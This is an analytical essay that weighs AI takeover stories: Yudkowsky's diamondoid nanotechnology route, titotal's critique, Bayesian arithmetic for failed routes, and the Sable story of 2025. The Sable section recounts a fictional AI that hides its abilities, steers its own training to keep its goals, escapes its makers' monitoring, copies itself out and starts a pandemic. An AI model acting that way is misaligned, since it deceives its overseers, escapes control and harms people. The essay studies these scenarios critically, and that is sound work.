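|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose factory of diamondoid that copies itself is possible in principle | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Something self-copying and better than ordinary life is possible in some material | 95% | Above 95% |
| Something like a very powerful nanofactory will appear | About 50% | No figure |
| It will be made of diamondoid | About 5% | No figure |

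They agree less about other materials than they appear to. Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more impressive and more programmable than living things, while titotal meant only something more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and said he had no idea how much more. titotal's figure for diamondoid is low because somebody would have to solve many separate problems, and a single unworkable step would make the design fail. Kokotajlo said he had more or less made up his 50 percent, and suspected that titotal had made up his figures too.

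Kokotajlo thinks a diamondoid factory is probably possible but very unlikely to be built, because an adequate design in another material would probably take far less work to find. He defends the story as a whole but gives its diamond part about a 5 percent chance.

titotal thought experiments would be the bottleneck. An AI that hires people to run its laboratory has to work at human speed, and an AI that wants to do without them must first build an automated laboratory, which also takes people and probably more than a few years. Accurate simulations of molecules can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, so the AI couldn't simply calculate its way past the experiments. Kokotajlo answered that people would serve only as the AIs' hands, while the AIs did the thinking, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or a few years at most.

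Another commenter tried to separate thinking from experiment. He imagined 10,000 of the best human scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking for a billion years. They would have roughly as much computing power as the AI and could run only the same experiments. He put their chance of designing the technology at about 40 percent, and expected a superintelligence to do better. The scenario helps clarify the dispute, but the number is another guess, and more thinking time won't persuade a reader who believes that what's missing is laboratory data.

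Kokotajlo's estimate for the laboratory also assumed that the superintelligences had "an obedient human nation of servants". titotal asked why nobody in that nation would warn the rest of the world, and doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate. Kokotajlo clarified that he hadn't claimed the AIs would work in secret, which he thought would be significantly harder. But Yudkowsky's story begins with an AI that has only an internet connection and some unsuspecting helpers, while a million superintelligences that already command a nation have finished much of the takeover. Kokotajlo therefore gives a reason to expect extraordinary technology after AIs become powerful, but much less reason to think that one hidden AI could use it to become powerful.

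In a November 2023 comment on titotal's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" led people to worry that nobody currently knows how to build diamond lattices by mechanosynthesis. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the strong bonds inside most molecules. The new phrase covers far more materials, so at least one of them is much more likely to work, but it leaves a chemist with a less specific claim to check.

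Changing the material may also make the machinery less precise. Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that the supposed advantage of diamondoid parts is that they are stiff enough to move single atoms with precision. Softer machinery would behave more like a living cell, where molecules drift, each operation succeeds only some of the time, and other machinery has to repair the failures and recycle the waste. Such a machine could still be dangerous, but an engineer would have much less reason to prefer it to biology.

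### Turning the air into diamond

One commenter on the post tried to show that the story fails for lack of energy. He estimated that the atmosphere contains about 10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules), that turning one mole into diamond takes about 390 kilojoules, and that the Earth receives about 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. He concluded that converting 1 percent of the atmosphere would take thousands of years, even with all the world's sunlight.

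His own figures don't give that answer. Converting all 10²⁰ moles would take

10²⁰ × 390,000 ÷ 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 12 years, and 1 percent would take about 45 days. Another commenter noticed part of the problem and arrived at roughly 30 years for the whole amount, after rounding up.

Neither of them questioned the number of moles, which looks like a count for the whole atmosphere. The air weighs about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and a mole of it weighs about 0.029 kilograms, so there are about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air. Only about 0.04 percent of that is carbon dioxide, or some 7 × 10¹⁶ moles. The sum then becomes

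7 × 10¹⁶ × 390,000 ÷ 10¹⁷ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁵ seconds,

which is about three days for all the carbon dioxide in the air.

Machines could never use all the sunlight. If they captured a thousandth of it as useful energy, converting all the carbon dioxide would take about nine years, and converting 1 percent of the gas would take about a month. That 1 percent would make about 8 billion tonnes of diamond, and a third commenter asked whether this was far more than the machines would need to kill everyone. The calculation also leaves out the time a small number of machines would need to multiply until they could capture that much light. They might never manage it, for any of the reasons titotal gives. But energy alone doesn't rule the story out, and a reader who accepted the first calculation would have rejected the story because of an arithmetic mistake.

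### Was the nanotechnology only an example?

Some readers objected that, even if all of titotal's chemistry was right, he had mostly described difficulties that human researchers had met and had given little reason to think a superintelligence couldn't overcome them. titotal replied that he had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole. He had investigated one method that Yudkowsky had proposed, and the difficulties people have met are relevant to whether it would work.

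The larger disagreement was about whether the failure of the nanotechnology would weaken the conclusion. Several commenters said it wouldn't. One noted that Yudkowsky had often said so himself, and others thought weaker AIs or engineered microbes would be dangerous enough. Kokotajlo added that people in the nineteenth century could have predicted that the twentieth would produce marvels such as aeroplanes without being able to say how to build them. He thought the failure of an amateur's first guess about nanotechnology was very little evidence about what superintelligences could do. Others disagreed about how little evidence it was, using the analogy of a ship that somebody keeps predicting will sink.

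One commenter agreed that humanity could be vulnerable without nanotechnology, but argued that the version in which everyone dies with no warning and no sign of preparation depends on nanotechnology. If an AI can build self-copying factories quickly and without a long series of experiments, it can make its own computers and doesn't need the world's supply chains. Otherwise, it has to keep those supply chains running or replace them, and people may notice. Another reader said he knew of no other scheme for an instant, undetectable takeover that didn't rely on new physics.

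*AGI Ruin* partly supports both sides. It mentions other ways for an AI to become dangerous, such as building a smarter successor on hacked computers or treating people as machinery that it can manipulate, so Yudkowsky plainly didn't think that everything depended on nanotechnology. But he gives these other routes only a phrase each. He tells the nanotechnology story to support the claim that a powerful mind would easily gain overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure", and he says that the lower bounds from nanotechnology "are sufficient to carry the point". If those lower bounds aren't attainable, the claim needs other support.

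In Yudkowsky's story, nanotechnology both kills everyone and replaces the industry that people used to run. An engineered disease might kill everyone instead, but the AI would still need to survive without the people who maintain its hardware, a problem AI Impacts raised. It might solve that problem more slowly and still win. But slower plans give people more chances to notice and intervene, and they give much less support to his picture of everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second.

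## How far should belief move when one step fails?

In the comments on titotal's 2023 post about the nanotechnology story, someone replied that an AI wouldn't need diamond-like machines, because highly engineered bacteria could also kill everyone. Commenters then argued about what readers should do when an author's example fails and somebody offers another. One told a fable in which Alice keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on heat and steel, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will still sink, because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter granted that she could be right, but thought people who notice her changing the cause should lower their belief in the sinking somewhat, particularly if she has blamed the boilers many times before.

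According to the reply, the original theory was that someone would sabotage the ship. People had asked how anyone could sink a ship, and an exploding boiler was one possible answer, not the reason for expecting the ship to sink. A longer comment then named the saboteur MacGyver, after the television hero who improvises gadgets from whatever is around. In this parody of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Alice publishes a 43-point list of reasons to fear MacGyver, and her second point uses the boilers as an example of what he might do. Bob answers at length that blowing them up would be harder than she thinks. The commenter's illustrative credence that the ship would sink was 56.4 percent both before and after reading Bob's answer.

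The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Alice's critic asked only for "some" reduction in belief, and MacGyver said only that the change was too small to measure, meaning less than about 0.1 percentage points. The size of the change depends on how much credence one gave the boilers at first.

### The arithmetic of a failed route

Let F be the capability claim that the AI could take over, and let S be the claim that the route in a particular story works. Then S implies F.

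Imagine 100 equally likely ways the world might be. In 80 of them F is true, and in 30 of those 80 the story's route works. A critic then shows that the route doesn't work. The reader crosses out the 30 cases in which it does, which leaves 70. F is true in 50 of them, so the reader's credence in F should now be 50 ÷ 70, or about 0.71. In general,

P(F | not S) = (P(F) − P(S)) ÷ (1 − P(S)),

where P(F | not S) is the credence in F after learning that S is false. Subtracting this from P(F) gives the drop:

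P(S) × (1 − P(F)) ÷ (1 − P(S)).

| Credence in F before | Credence in the story's route | Credence in F after the route fails | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 8.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.0 |

The more a reader relied on the story as proof, the more confidence they lose when it fails. The most confident reader in the table relied on it heavily and loses the most, with doubt about F rising tenfold, from 1 percent to 10. A reader who was 99 percent sure because of the general argument, and gave this particular story only 5 percent, would lose about 0.05 percentage points.

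An author can therefore treat a story as a dispensable example, or as strong evidence for the capability claim, but not as both. Yudkowsky wrote that the lower bounds from nanotechnology were enough to carry his point. A reader who took him at his word and had little other reason to believe the capability claim is close to the last row of the table, and should lose several points if the nanotechnology doesn't work. Kokotajlo is closer to the middle row. He gave about 50 percent to the arrival of something like a very powerful nanofactory and about 5 percent to a diamondoid one. If somebody proved that diamondoid factories were impossible, his 50 percent should fall to

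(0.50 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.47.

He could fairly say that the diamond had hardly mattered to him.

The credence of 0.80 already included every other route the reader had thought of, plus some allowance for routes nobody had thought of. The formula removes only the cases in which this route works. Raising the credence again on the grounds that the AI would find another way counts those other routes twice.

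### What an unchanged 56.4 percent implies

MacGyver's author can only be right about the size of the change if the boilers had very little credence to lose. Suppose first that MacGyver certainly wants to sink the ship and will use any route that works. Then the credence that the ship will sink equals the credence that he can sink it. If *s* is the credence that the boiler route works, a drop of less than 0.1 points requires

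0.436 × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) < 0.001,

so *s* has to be below about 0.23 percent, or roughly 1 in 440. That would be a strange figure for anyone who offers the boilers as a serious example of how he might do it. Even if only changes of a full percentage point counted as measurable, the limit would be about 2.2 percent.

But Bob doesn't prove that the boilers can't explode. He argues that it would be difficult, and admits that he is guessing about MacGyver. Evidence like this lowers the credence in the route without removing it. If that credence falls from *s* to *t*, and the evidence bears on nothing else, the drop in F is

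(*s* − *t*) × (1 − P(F)) ÷ (1 − *s*).

If someone lowered their probability for the boiler route from 10 percent to 5, their probability of the ship sinking would fall from 56.4 percent to about 54. To keep that drop within 0.1 points, they could lower the boiler route by no more than about 0.21 points. So Bob's caution helps MacGyver's author only if Bob's whole reply hardly changed the author's estimate for the boiler route.

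Another commenter suggested a comparison with chess. Somebody predicts that MacGyver can win from a certain position with a particular sequence of ten moves, tries to demonstrate it, and loses. Observers should then doubt a little that the position is winning, because the sequence was a reason to think so. But the person demonstrating may have played badly, and MacGyver might have won with the same plan. People's failure to build something is similarly uncertain evidence about what an AI could build. The ten months in Nottingham should lower a reader's credence in diamond machinery, but not to zero.

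A better defence for the commenter is that 56.4 percent was a credence that the ship *would* sink. MacGyver might be able to sink it but not want to. If his wishes have nothing to do with which routes work, that credence is the chance that he would try multiplied by the chance that he could succeed, and very different pairs of numbers can give 56.4 percent.

| Chance that he would try | Chance that he could succeed | Most credence the boiler route could have had, if its failure costs less than 0.1 points |
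|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.564 | 0.23% |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 2.7% |
| 0.57 | 0.99 | 15% |

In the last row, the commenter is nearly certain that MacGyver could sink the ship and mainly doubts that he wants to. They could give the boiler route a 15 percent chance, see it fail completely, and still consistently report 56.4 percent. But we can then learn very little from that figure about whether sabotage is feasible, which is what the boiler example was meant to help settle. A reader who wants to know how much a failed story matters should keep the credence that he could sink the ship separate from the credence that he wants to, because multiplying them can hide a change in one.

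### When another method can do the job

The formula applies when the reader learns that a whole route fails and learns nothing else. Critics usually find something narrower, such as a fault in one method of carrying out one step. In the five-step example with two independent methods for each step, the credence in the takeover was 0.62. If one method turns out not to work, its step depends on the remaining method, which works with probability 0.7. The other four steps keep both methods, so the new credence is

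0.7 × (1 − 0.3²)⁴ ≈ 0.48.

How far the credence falls when one method fails depends on how many other methods remain for that step. The failure would lower the credence only from 0.87 to 0.82 if every step had three methods, but from 0.17 to zero if every step had one.

What the critic found out about the other steps also matters. Suppose a critic checks all five methods in the story and finds that one fails but the other four work. Four steps are now certain to succeed, and the fifth still has its second method, so the credence rises from 0.62 to 0.70, even though the critic has shown that the story as written could not happen. A headline such as "expert debunks AI takeover story" would lead readers to lower their credence when they should raise it. titotal didn't report that the other steps work, since he examined the diamond machinery and didn't set out to confirm the rest of the plan.

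A replacement also has to do the same job as the method it replaces. One commenter agreed that the engineered bacteria that began the argument would be much easier to make than tiny diamond machines, but doubted that the bacteria could spread without people noticing and responding, or that anyone could make them reliable enough to strike at a set time. If these doubts are justified, bacteria might still support the claim that an AI could kill a great many people, but not the claim that everyone would die without warning.

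A commenter in the same discussion brought up the Great Oxidation Event, in which microbes that released oxygen transformed the Earth's atmosphere more than two billion years ago and probably poisoned many other microbes. The commenter asked how long it had taken, and whether we could have stopped it if we had been anaerobic organisms (ones that live without oxygen) at the time. The event is excellent evidence that living things can change the whole atmosphere, but it was extremely slow, so it can't replace the scenario of machines that kill everyone within a second.

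### When one obstacle blocks many routes

One method's failure is often evidence that others will fail, because whatever stopped it may stop them too. The discussion so far has left this out. In the earlier example with a strong or weak AI, each method works with probability 0.9 if the AI is strong and 0.5 if it is weak, and the reader initially thinks the two are equally likely. With two methods for each step, the reader's credence in the takeover is 0.59.

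Now one method fails. This is much more likely with a weak AI (0.5) than with a strong one (0.1), so the chance that the AI is strong falls from one half to

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

Recalculating the five steps with this figure gives a credence of about 0.28. Losing one method now lowers credence by about 32 points, compared with 14 when the methods were independent, because the failure also makes the reader doubt the nine methods that nobody has checked.

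How far belief should move depends on why the method failed. In the nanotechnology case, one reason was that the simulated tools could stick together if their carbon ends met. That problem is specific to one kind of tool, and a machine built from something else might avoid it.

A person who runs a molecular nanotechnology company described a much wider obstacle in the same discussion. Chemists can't calculate exactly how a large group of atoms will behave, so they use approximations. According to this commenter, the reactions involved in building with diamond need methods whose running time grows with roughly the seventh power of the number of electrons. Doubling the number of electrons then multiplies the work by

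2⁷ = 128.

Faster methods require work that grows with the third or fourth power of the system's size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 8 or 16, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences that decide what happens. The commenter had also found it hard to get laboratory results to match the simulations. They concluded that a person or an AI who wanted such machines would need years of experiments.

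If that is right, it counts against any plan, not just those involving diamond, in which an AI designs an entirely new kind of molecular machine by calculation alone and gets it right the first time. It doesn't affect plans that rely on hacking, fraud or stolen weapons. It also doesn't show that the machines are impossible, and the commenter doesn't think they are, since the company exists to build them.

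Another participant replied that slow methods don't prove that no shortcut exists. Protein folding is also very hard in general, yet AlphaFold 2 provided one. The commenter from the nanotechnology company answered that biologists had already measured the structures of a huge number of proteins, which provided training data and a way to check the program's predictions. Nobody has similar measurements for the parts of diamond machines. The other participant thought that a superintelligence might notice patterns in existing data that people have missed, or persuade a laboratory by email to make a few well-chosen measurements.

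The argument about data is convincing against the one-week timetable in Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the story. It is much less so against an AI that can wait several years and get people to run experiments for it, although that AI has to stay unnoticed for longer. The need for data therefore blocks a group of fast, secret routes but leaves slower ones open.

This also helps with the dispute about whether nanotechnology was essential to Yudkowsky's argument. One commenter complained that he calls one-shot nanotechnology inessential, yet uses it in every example he gives when pressed. That is an overstatement, because *AGI Ruin* briefly mentions other routes. But if most of an author's examples need an AI to design new machines correctly on the first attempt, they are closer to one reason than to several, and a good objection to that ability weakens them all.

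A commenter who thought titotal's evidence missed the point said they would have been persuaded by a physical argument that rules out a large part of what an AI might try, in the way that physics rules out an AI crashing the Moon into the Earth. Such an argument might show, for instance, that small machines can't store enough energy to form the chemical bonds they would need. The request is sensible, since such an argument would apply to an AI of any intelligence, but it is too strict as a condition for changing one's mind at all. An obstacle that delays an AI by ten years, or makes its work visible, can still defeat a plan that depends on speed and secrecy.

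### Why the author chose this example

Alice's critic also asked what would happen if every example failed. Some people say that MacGyver can't sink the ship, and those who disagree come up with ten plausible ways he could. If all ten failed, it would be hard to remain as confident that he could sink it, because these were supposed to be the clearest cases. One failure should then lower confidence too, though by less.

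A simple model shows how far belief should move when a route fails. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.80 in the capability claim. If the claim is true, each of the ten routes has an independent 30 percent chance of working, and the AI may also have routes that nobody has described. If the claim is false, none of the ten works. The first failure lowers the credence from 0.80 to 0.74. After ten failures it is 0.10, but a reader who dismissed each failure as only one example would still be at 0.80.

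These numbers apply to ten equally good routes. But an author who wants to persuade people will usually start with the best route available. If the route that specialists had analysed most carefully fails, a reader should also think less of the less carefully analysed ones. For Yudkowsky that route was nanotechnology, so its failure would be more informative than that of a route he had mentioned in passing.

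But authors also choose examples because they are vivid, easy to explain, or sometimes safe to publish. When somebody asked about the engineered bacteria, one participant answered that it would be dangerous to explain exactly which kind could do the damage. Another joked that they knew a way to stop any engineered bacteria but couldn't reveal it either. An outsider who hears only that there is a secret attack and a secret defence has no more reason to believe either side than before.

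An author may well have a good reason for keeping a better example private, in which case the failure of the public one is weaker evidence against the author's full case. Readers still can't give the private example much more weight than they give the author's word. One commenter worried that a field which keeps its best arguments private will attract people who are inclined to trust it and drive away those who aren't. They proposed letting a sceptic with relevant expertise, trusted by both sides, examine the argument under a binding promise of secrecy. The public would then learn whether somebody outside the group thought the attack worked, without learning how it works.

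### What a mistake says about the person who made it

Most readers can't inspect the boilers. They believe Alice partly because she seems to know about ships, so when she is wrong about the boilers, they should also wonder about the rest of what she told them.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Alice is a good judge of ships. A good judge would be right about the boilers 90 percent of the time and a poor judge 40 percent. The reader gives the sinking a credence of 0.70 if she is a good judge and 0.20 if she is a poor one, which makes 0.55 overall. Bob then shows that she was wrong. The chance that she is a good judge falls to

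(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28,

and the reader's credence in the sinking falls to about 0.34. I have kept the boilers themselves out of this sum, so the whole fall comes from trusting Alice less.

Readers who accepted the general argument after thinking it through for themselves, without relying on Yudkowsky's knowledge of chemistry, should lose little confidence in it if he turns out to be wrong about diamond. Readers who believed his whole list because he seemed to have mastered every subject on it should lose more. The kind of mistake also matters, because a habit of calling uncertain things definite is much stronger evidence of poor judgement than one wrong guess about a material.

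The same applies to critics. A company has now reported placing carbon pairs on silicon, so readers who relied on titotal's sense of what is difficult should trust it slightly less, though his larger claims about factories may still be right.

### Confirmed steps and failed steps

A reader's present credence has to equal the average of the credences they might hold after a test, with each one weighted by how likely they think it is. This rule is known as *conservation of expected evidence*. For a test of whether a story's route works,

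P(F) = P(S) × P(F | S) + P(not S) × P(F | not S).

For the reader who gave F a credence of 0.80 and the route 0.30, there is a 30 percent chance that credence in F will rise by 20 points, to certainty, and a 70 percent chance that it will fall by 8.6. Each change multiplied by its probability comes to 6 points, so the two cancel. Anyone who would become more confident in a story when a step is confirmed must therefore become less confident when that step fails.

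A failed step can lower belief in a route much more than a success raises it. Suppose a reader gives a route a credence of 0.40 and is already 95 percent sure that an AI could manage one of its necessary steps, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A success raises the credence only to about 0.42, because the reader expected it, while a failure lowers it to zero. Yudkowsky could fairly cite AlphaFold 2 as a success for his story. But anyone who raised their credence because of it also has to lower it when experimenters can't image a diamond surface clearly, and raise it again, a little, when other experimenters place carbon on silicon.

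MacGyver's author accepted this symmetry for the boilers, and would have raised their credence in an explosion a little if Bob had leaned equally cautiously the other way. They could consistently apply the same rule to the sinking if, when sure that MacGyver wanted to sink the ship, they would also have put the chance of a sinking at about 56.4 percent after seeing proof that he *could* blow up the boilers. Very few people would react like that, since the proof would show that he had a way to sink the ship.

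Alice's critic made a similar point by imagining a world in which people who asked how MacGyver could sink the ship got no examples, only the answer that he could improvise well enough to do it. The critic would believe in the danger less in that world, and thought most people would too. Each failed example makes the real world a little more like that one.

The rule also gives a simple result for someone who became more worried after reading a story. Suppose their credence in F was 0.60, and the story described a route they had never considered, with a 25 percent chance of working whether or not any of the others did. Their credence should rise to

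1 − (0.40 × 0.75) = 0.70.

If the route then fails, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60, which is what the reader believed before the story. People may find it hard to return to that number, given the experiment in which a story kept influencing readers after they learned it was inaccurate.

A reader can expect to become less worried without violating conservation of expected evidence. With a credence of 0.80 in F and 0.05 in the route, there is a 95 percent chance of a drop of about 1 point and a 5 percent chance of a rise of 20 points. The reader can predict the direction quite confidently, but the average change is zero. Similarly, when a forecaster estimates whether an event will occur before a deadline, the probability falls slightly on most days because nothing happens, and on one day it may jump. So a small drop after each of many failed stories isn't a sign of irrationality,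 but the absence of any drop probably is, if the reader found the stories convincing at first.

### A procedure for readers

Someone who reads a takeover story and then a criticism of it can work through the following steps. The numbers will be rough, but writing them down makes it harder to change them later.

1. Before reading the criticism, write down one credence for the capability claim and another for the story's route. Leave out whether anyone will build such an AI and whether it would want to take over. Suppose the figures are 0.80 and 0.30.
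2. Decide what the critic has shown. A law of physics that forbids a step removes the route, whereas a failed experiment by people only makes it less likely. If the route falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the capability claim falls by 0.20 × 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 6 points, to 0.74.
3. If the fault lies in one method, look for another that does the same job at the same speed and with the same secrecy. Include that method when estimating what is left of the plan, but don't add credence for a route that the 0.80 already covered.
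4. Write down the reason for the failure and go through the other routes with it. Lower the credence further if the same reason would stop them too, and don't if it applies only to this one.
5. Find out why the author used this example. Its failure matters more if the author thought it was the best one available, and less if it was only the easiest to explain.
6. Lower your trust in the author only as far as you had relied on it, and do the same for the critic if the criticism turns out to be wrong.
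7. Imagine that the critic had confirmed the step instead. If that would have made you more confident in the capability claim and the failure has made no difference, go back to the second step.

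## What was the Sable story of 2025 written to show, and does it show it?

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In Part I they argue for the claim in the title, in Part II they tell the story of an AI called Sable, and in Part III they propose an international ban on building superintelligence. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) summarizes the argument of Part I as follows. Engineers grow AI systems through training instead of writing them line by line, so they can't inspect a system to see what it will do. Training a system to succeed also gives it goals, which will probably differ from those its makers intended. A superintelligence with such goals would defeat humanity in a conflict.

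In the story, a company called Galvanic trains Sable, an AI that remembers what it learns, reasons mostly in strings of numbers, and performs better the more machines it runs on at once. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable's thinking drifts into a form that the company's safeguards don't recognise, and it begins to plan for itself. It solves a few problems but hides that it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture, because a proof would attract attention. It influences its own further training so that its aims survive, then steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gathers money and human helpers, sabotages rival AI projects, and starts a pandemic. People turn to AI for cures and to replace lost workers, which gives Sable more computing power and more control over the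 economy. Eventually it makes itself far more intelligent and no longer needs people, and everyone dies.

### A slow version, set near the present

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose this setup because it is "plausible and easy to write". They are unsure whether such events will happen soon, but they set the story near the present because a later start would need many invented details about the years in between. They expect the real future to be much stranger. A time traveller who tried to explain social media, globalisation and obesity to people in 1925 would have to change those people's whole view of the world, and the truth would sound less believable than a simpler invention. They therefore call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". By "plausible" they partly mean easy to believe, which is not always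 the same as probable, as the experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed.

They also slowed events down. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes the scenario as "especially slow and comprehensible". Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the book could then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the superintelligence of chapter 9. The slow version supports a stronger lower bound because it assumes a less capable AI for most of the plot. But it also gives people more time to notice Sable, so the story has to explain why they don't stop it.

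They made Galvanic fairly cautious for a similar reason. The company uses AI supervisors and honeypots, traps that tempt a system to misbehave where its makers can see it. They explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that readers might otherwise think Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies.

Sable often has more than one option, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story's choice of route is arbitrary. Near the end, for example, Sable can do without people once it has either enough automated factories or nanotechnology. This improves on the 2022 story, in which nanotechnology had to work. The most extravagant technology appears only after Sable has won. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they call that technology speculative and say it doesn't matter how close a superintelligence could get to the limits of physics.

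They also sketch three other ways the story could have begun. A breakthrough in learning or memory might produce a much more general intelligence. Progress might stall for years until researchers find a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually, with people patching each problem, until one ordinary day the world's AIs could take over if they worked together. These openings differ a great deal in how much warning people get, but they are only openings, and the third assumes that the AIs will one day be able to win.

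### What the story adds

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the reasoning of Part I, rather than the details of the story, must "ultimately carry the case". They suggest a few other purposes for the story.

The story may show that the claims in Part I fit together. Claims that look sound separately can conflict when they all have to be true of the same events. Part I depends heavily on the difficulty of *alignment*, getting an AI to have the goals its makers want. If alignment is that hard, Sable can't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals either. According to a review on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, Sable puts off becoming fully superintelligent until it has enough computing power to solve this problem. It also refrains from killing everyone early, because nobody would be left to maintain its data centres. The story therefore includes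 the step that AI Impacts found missing from many extinction stories, and it shows that hard alignment would slow the AI down as well as its makers.

That makes the book's case more coherent, but coherence is only the first of the four grades of possibility. A described route can show more than that when specialists can check it. In *the missing half of ai futurism debates*, the research group Epoch AI argues that showing a plausible engineering route is in some ways easier than forecasting, though it admits that it chose examples to suit its point. One example is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to put three satellites in fixed positions above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world. Engineers could check Clarke's plan against known physics. Unlike Clarke's plan, Sable's also depends on what its opponents do.

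The story may also make the danger vivid. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people find the danger much more real after imagining a particular path to ruin. *i enjoyed most of iabied*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, though the reviewer was not persuaded of the book's thesis. Clara Collier was less impressed, and in *More Was Possible* she complained of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the authors don't fully explain. A vivid story can get readers to take an argument seriously without supplying its missing premises.

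### The challenge to write another story

Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers who aren't persuaded by the Sable story to write an equally detailed story of how everything goes. In their experience, the AI in optimistic stories is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

This is a good exercise because someone who believes that "people would just switch it off" has to decide who notices the problem, what they see, and why their employer listens. Hirt and Markman found that working through a different outcome also reduces the bias that comes from imagining only one.

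It is less fair as a way of shifting the burden of proof. Any detailed story is improbable, including one that ends well. Yudkowsky and Soares excuse the details of their own story for this reason, so they can't fault an optimist's story for improbable details. They also use the arguments in Part I to judge what is "unrealistic". They would reject a story in which engineers align an AI because they argue in Part I that engineers can't, which is the claim the doubter disputes.

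The two sides also need to show different things. The Sable story supports the claim that an AI *could* kill everyone, while the book's title says that it *would*. A person can doubt the second claim without knowing how events will turn out, just as a juror can doubt a defendant's guilt without knowing who committed the crime. At least one optimistic story also existed already. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, published some months before the book, people keep control of their AI systems. That ending is about as detailed as the one in which they lose control, but like the Sable story, it doesn't prove that its outcome is likely.

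Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten stories of ruin, or a hundred, might be even more convincing than one. This would be true if somebody could draw possible futures at random. If 70 percent of them ended in ruin, the chance that ten random draws would all do so is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03.

Ten random draws that all ended in ruin would therefore be good evidence that the true share is higher than 70 percent. But authors choose how their stories end, so even a hundred stories by a pessimist or an optimist would not show what share of real paths would end in ruin.

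In a fairer challenge, both sides would start from the same situation, chosen by somebody else, and mark the first event where their stories diverge. For instance, the company might shut the system down after the first warning sign in one story but carry on in the other. The two sides could then argue about which is more likely and look at what companies have done.

### One AI far ahead of the others

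Alexander thinks the book is impressive but dislikes the Sable story. He calls parallel scaling, the technique that makes Sable smarter as it runs on more machines, a "deus ex machina". He doesn't find it especially implausible, but he sees it as an extra assumption that turns a story about many competing AIs improving over years into one about a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, this is their main disagreement with more moderate writers and they should spend more time defending it. If they don't think it is likely, he can't see why they included it, except to rig the story in their favour.

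*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* says the best guess is that there is such a jump, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. It compares two nuclear chain reactions, one in which each neutron leads to 0.98 new neutrons and one in which each leads to 1.02. After 500 generations, the first has shrunk to about 0.00004 of its original size, while the second has grown about 20,000-fold. The comparison shows that a small difference can have an enormous effect, but gives no reason to think that AI has a threshold of this kind. Calling the jump a best guess also means accepting Alexander's first alternative, so he can fairly ask for a longer defence of it.

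They add that their argument doesn't require a jump, and that it doesn't really matter whether one AI or a group carries out the plan. But without a jump, people would have years to study weaker systems and learn from their failures, and a group of AIs would have to cooperate against humanity without any of them giving the others away. Their conclusion might still hold, but it would need different premises.

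One test of the story is a 40-minute video retelling by AI in Context, a channel run by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The video's makers changed some details for simplicity and others to make Sable more like current systems. 80,000 Hours' resource page for the video, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to a list of the changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and to several critiques of the book.

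| Sable in the book | Sable in the video | Effect on what the reader must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Runs as one mind across 200,000 processors | Runs as many separate copies | No new scaling technique, but the copies must cooperate |
| Reasons in strings of numbers | Reasons in tokens, which are pieces of text | No new form of reasoning, but its makers could read its plans |
| Shapes its later training by how it solves problems | Retrains itself directly | A less subtle trick, but Sable needs the means to alter itself |
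| Hides that it could prove the Riemann hypothesis | The makers changed this | Little |
| Causes a pandemic with several waves | The makers simplified this | Little |

Replacing one mind with many copies makes more difference than it may seem. In the book, Sable thinks 100 vectors (strings of numbers) per second on each processor. Over 16 hours, that comes to

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors.

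If each vector is worth one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 16,000 years to think them all. (The book rounds the total down to a trillion and gives 14,000 years.) If each processor instead ran a separate copy at the same speed, each copy would get through only 5.76 million words, or 30 days of human thought. 200,000 people thinking for a month each might not make the same discoveries as one person thinking for 16,000 years.

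The change from numbers to text also gives people a better chance to stop Sable. In the book, the alarm fails because Sable's thoughts drift into unfamiliar concepts. If Sable reasons in text, its plans stay hidden only if it disguises them or its makers neglect to read them. The video's story therefore assumes fewer technical breakthroughs but more deception or carelessness.

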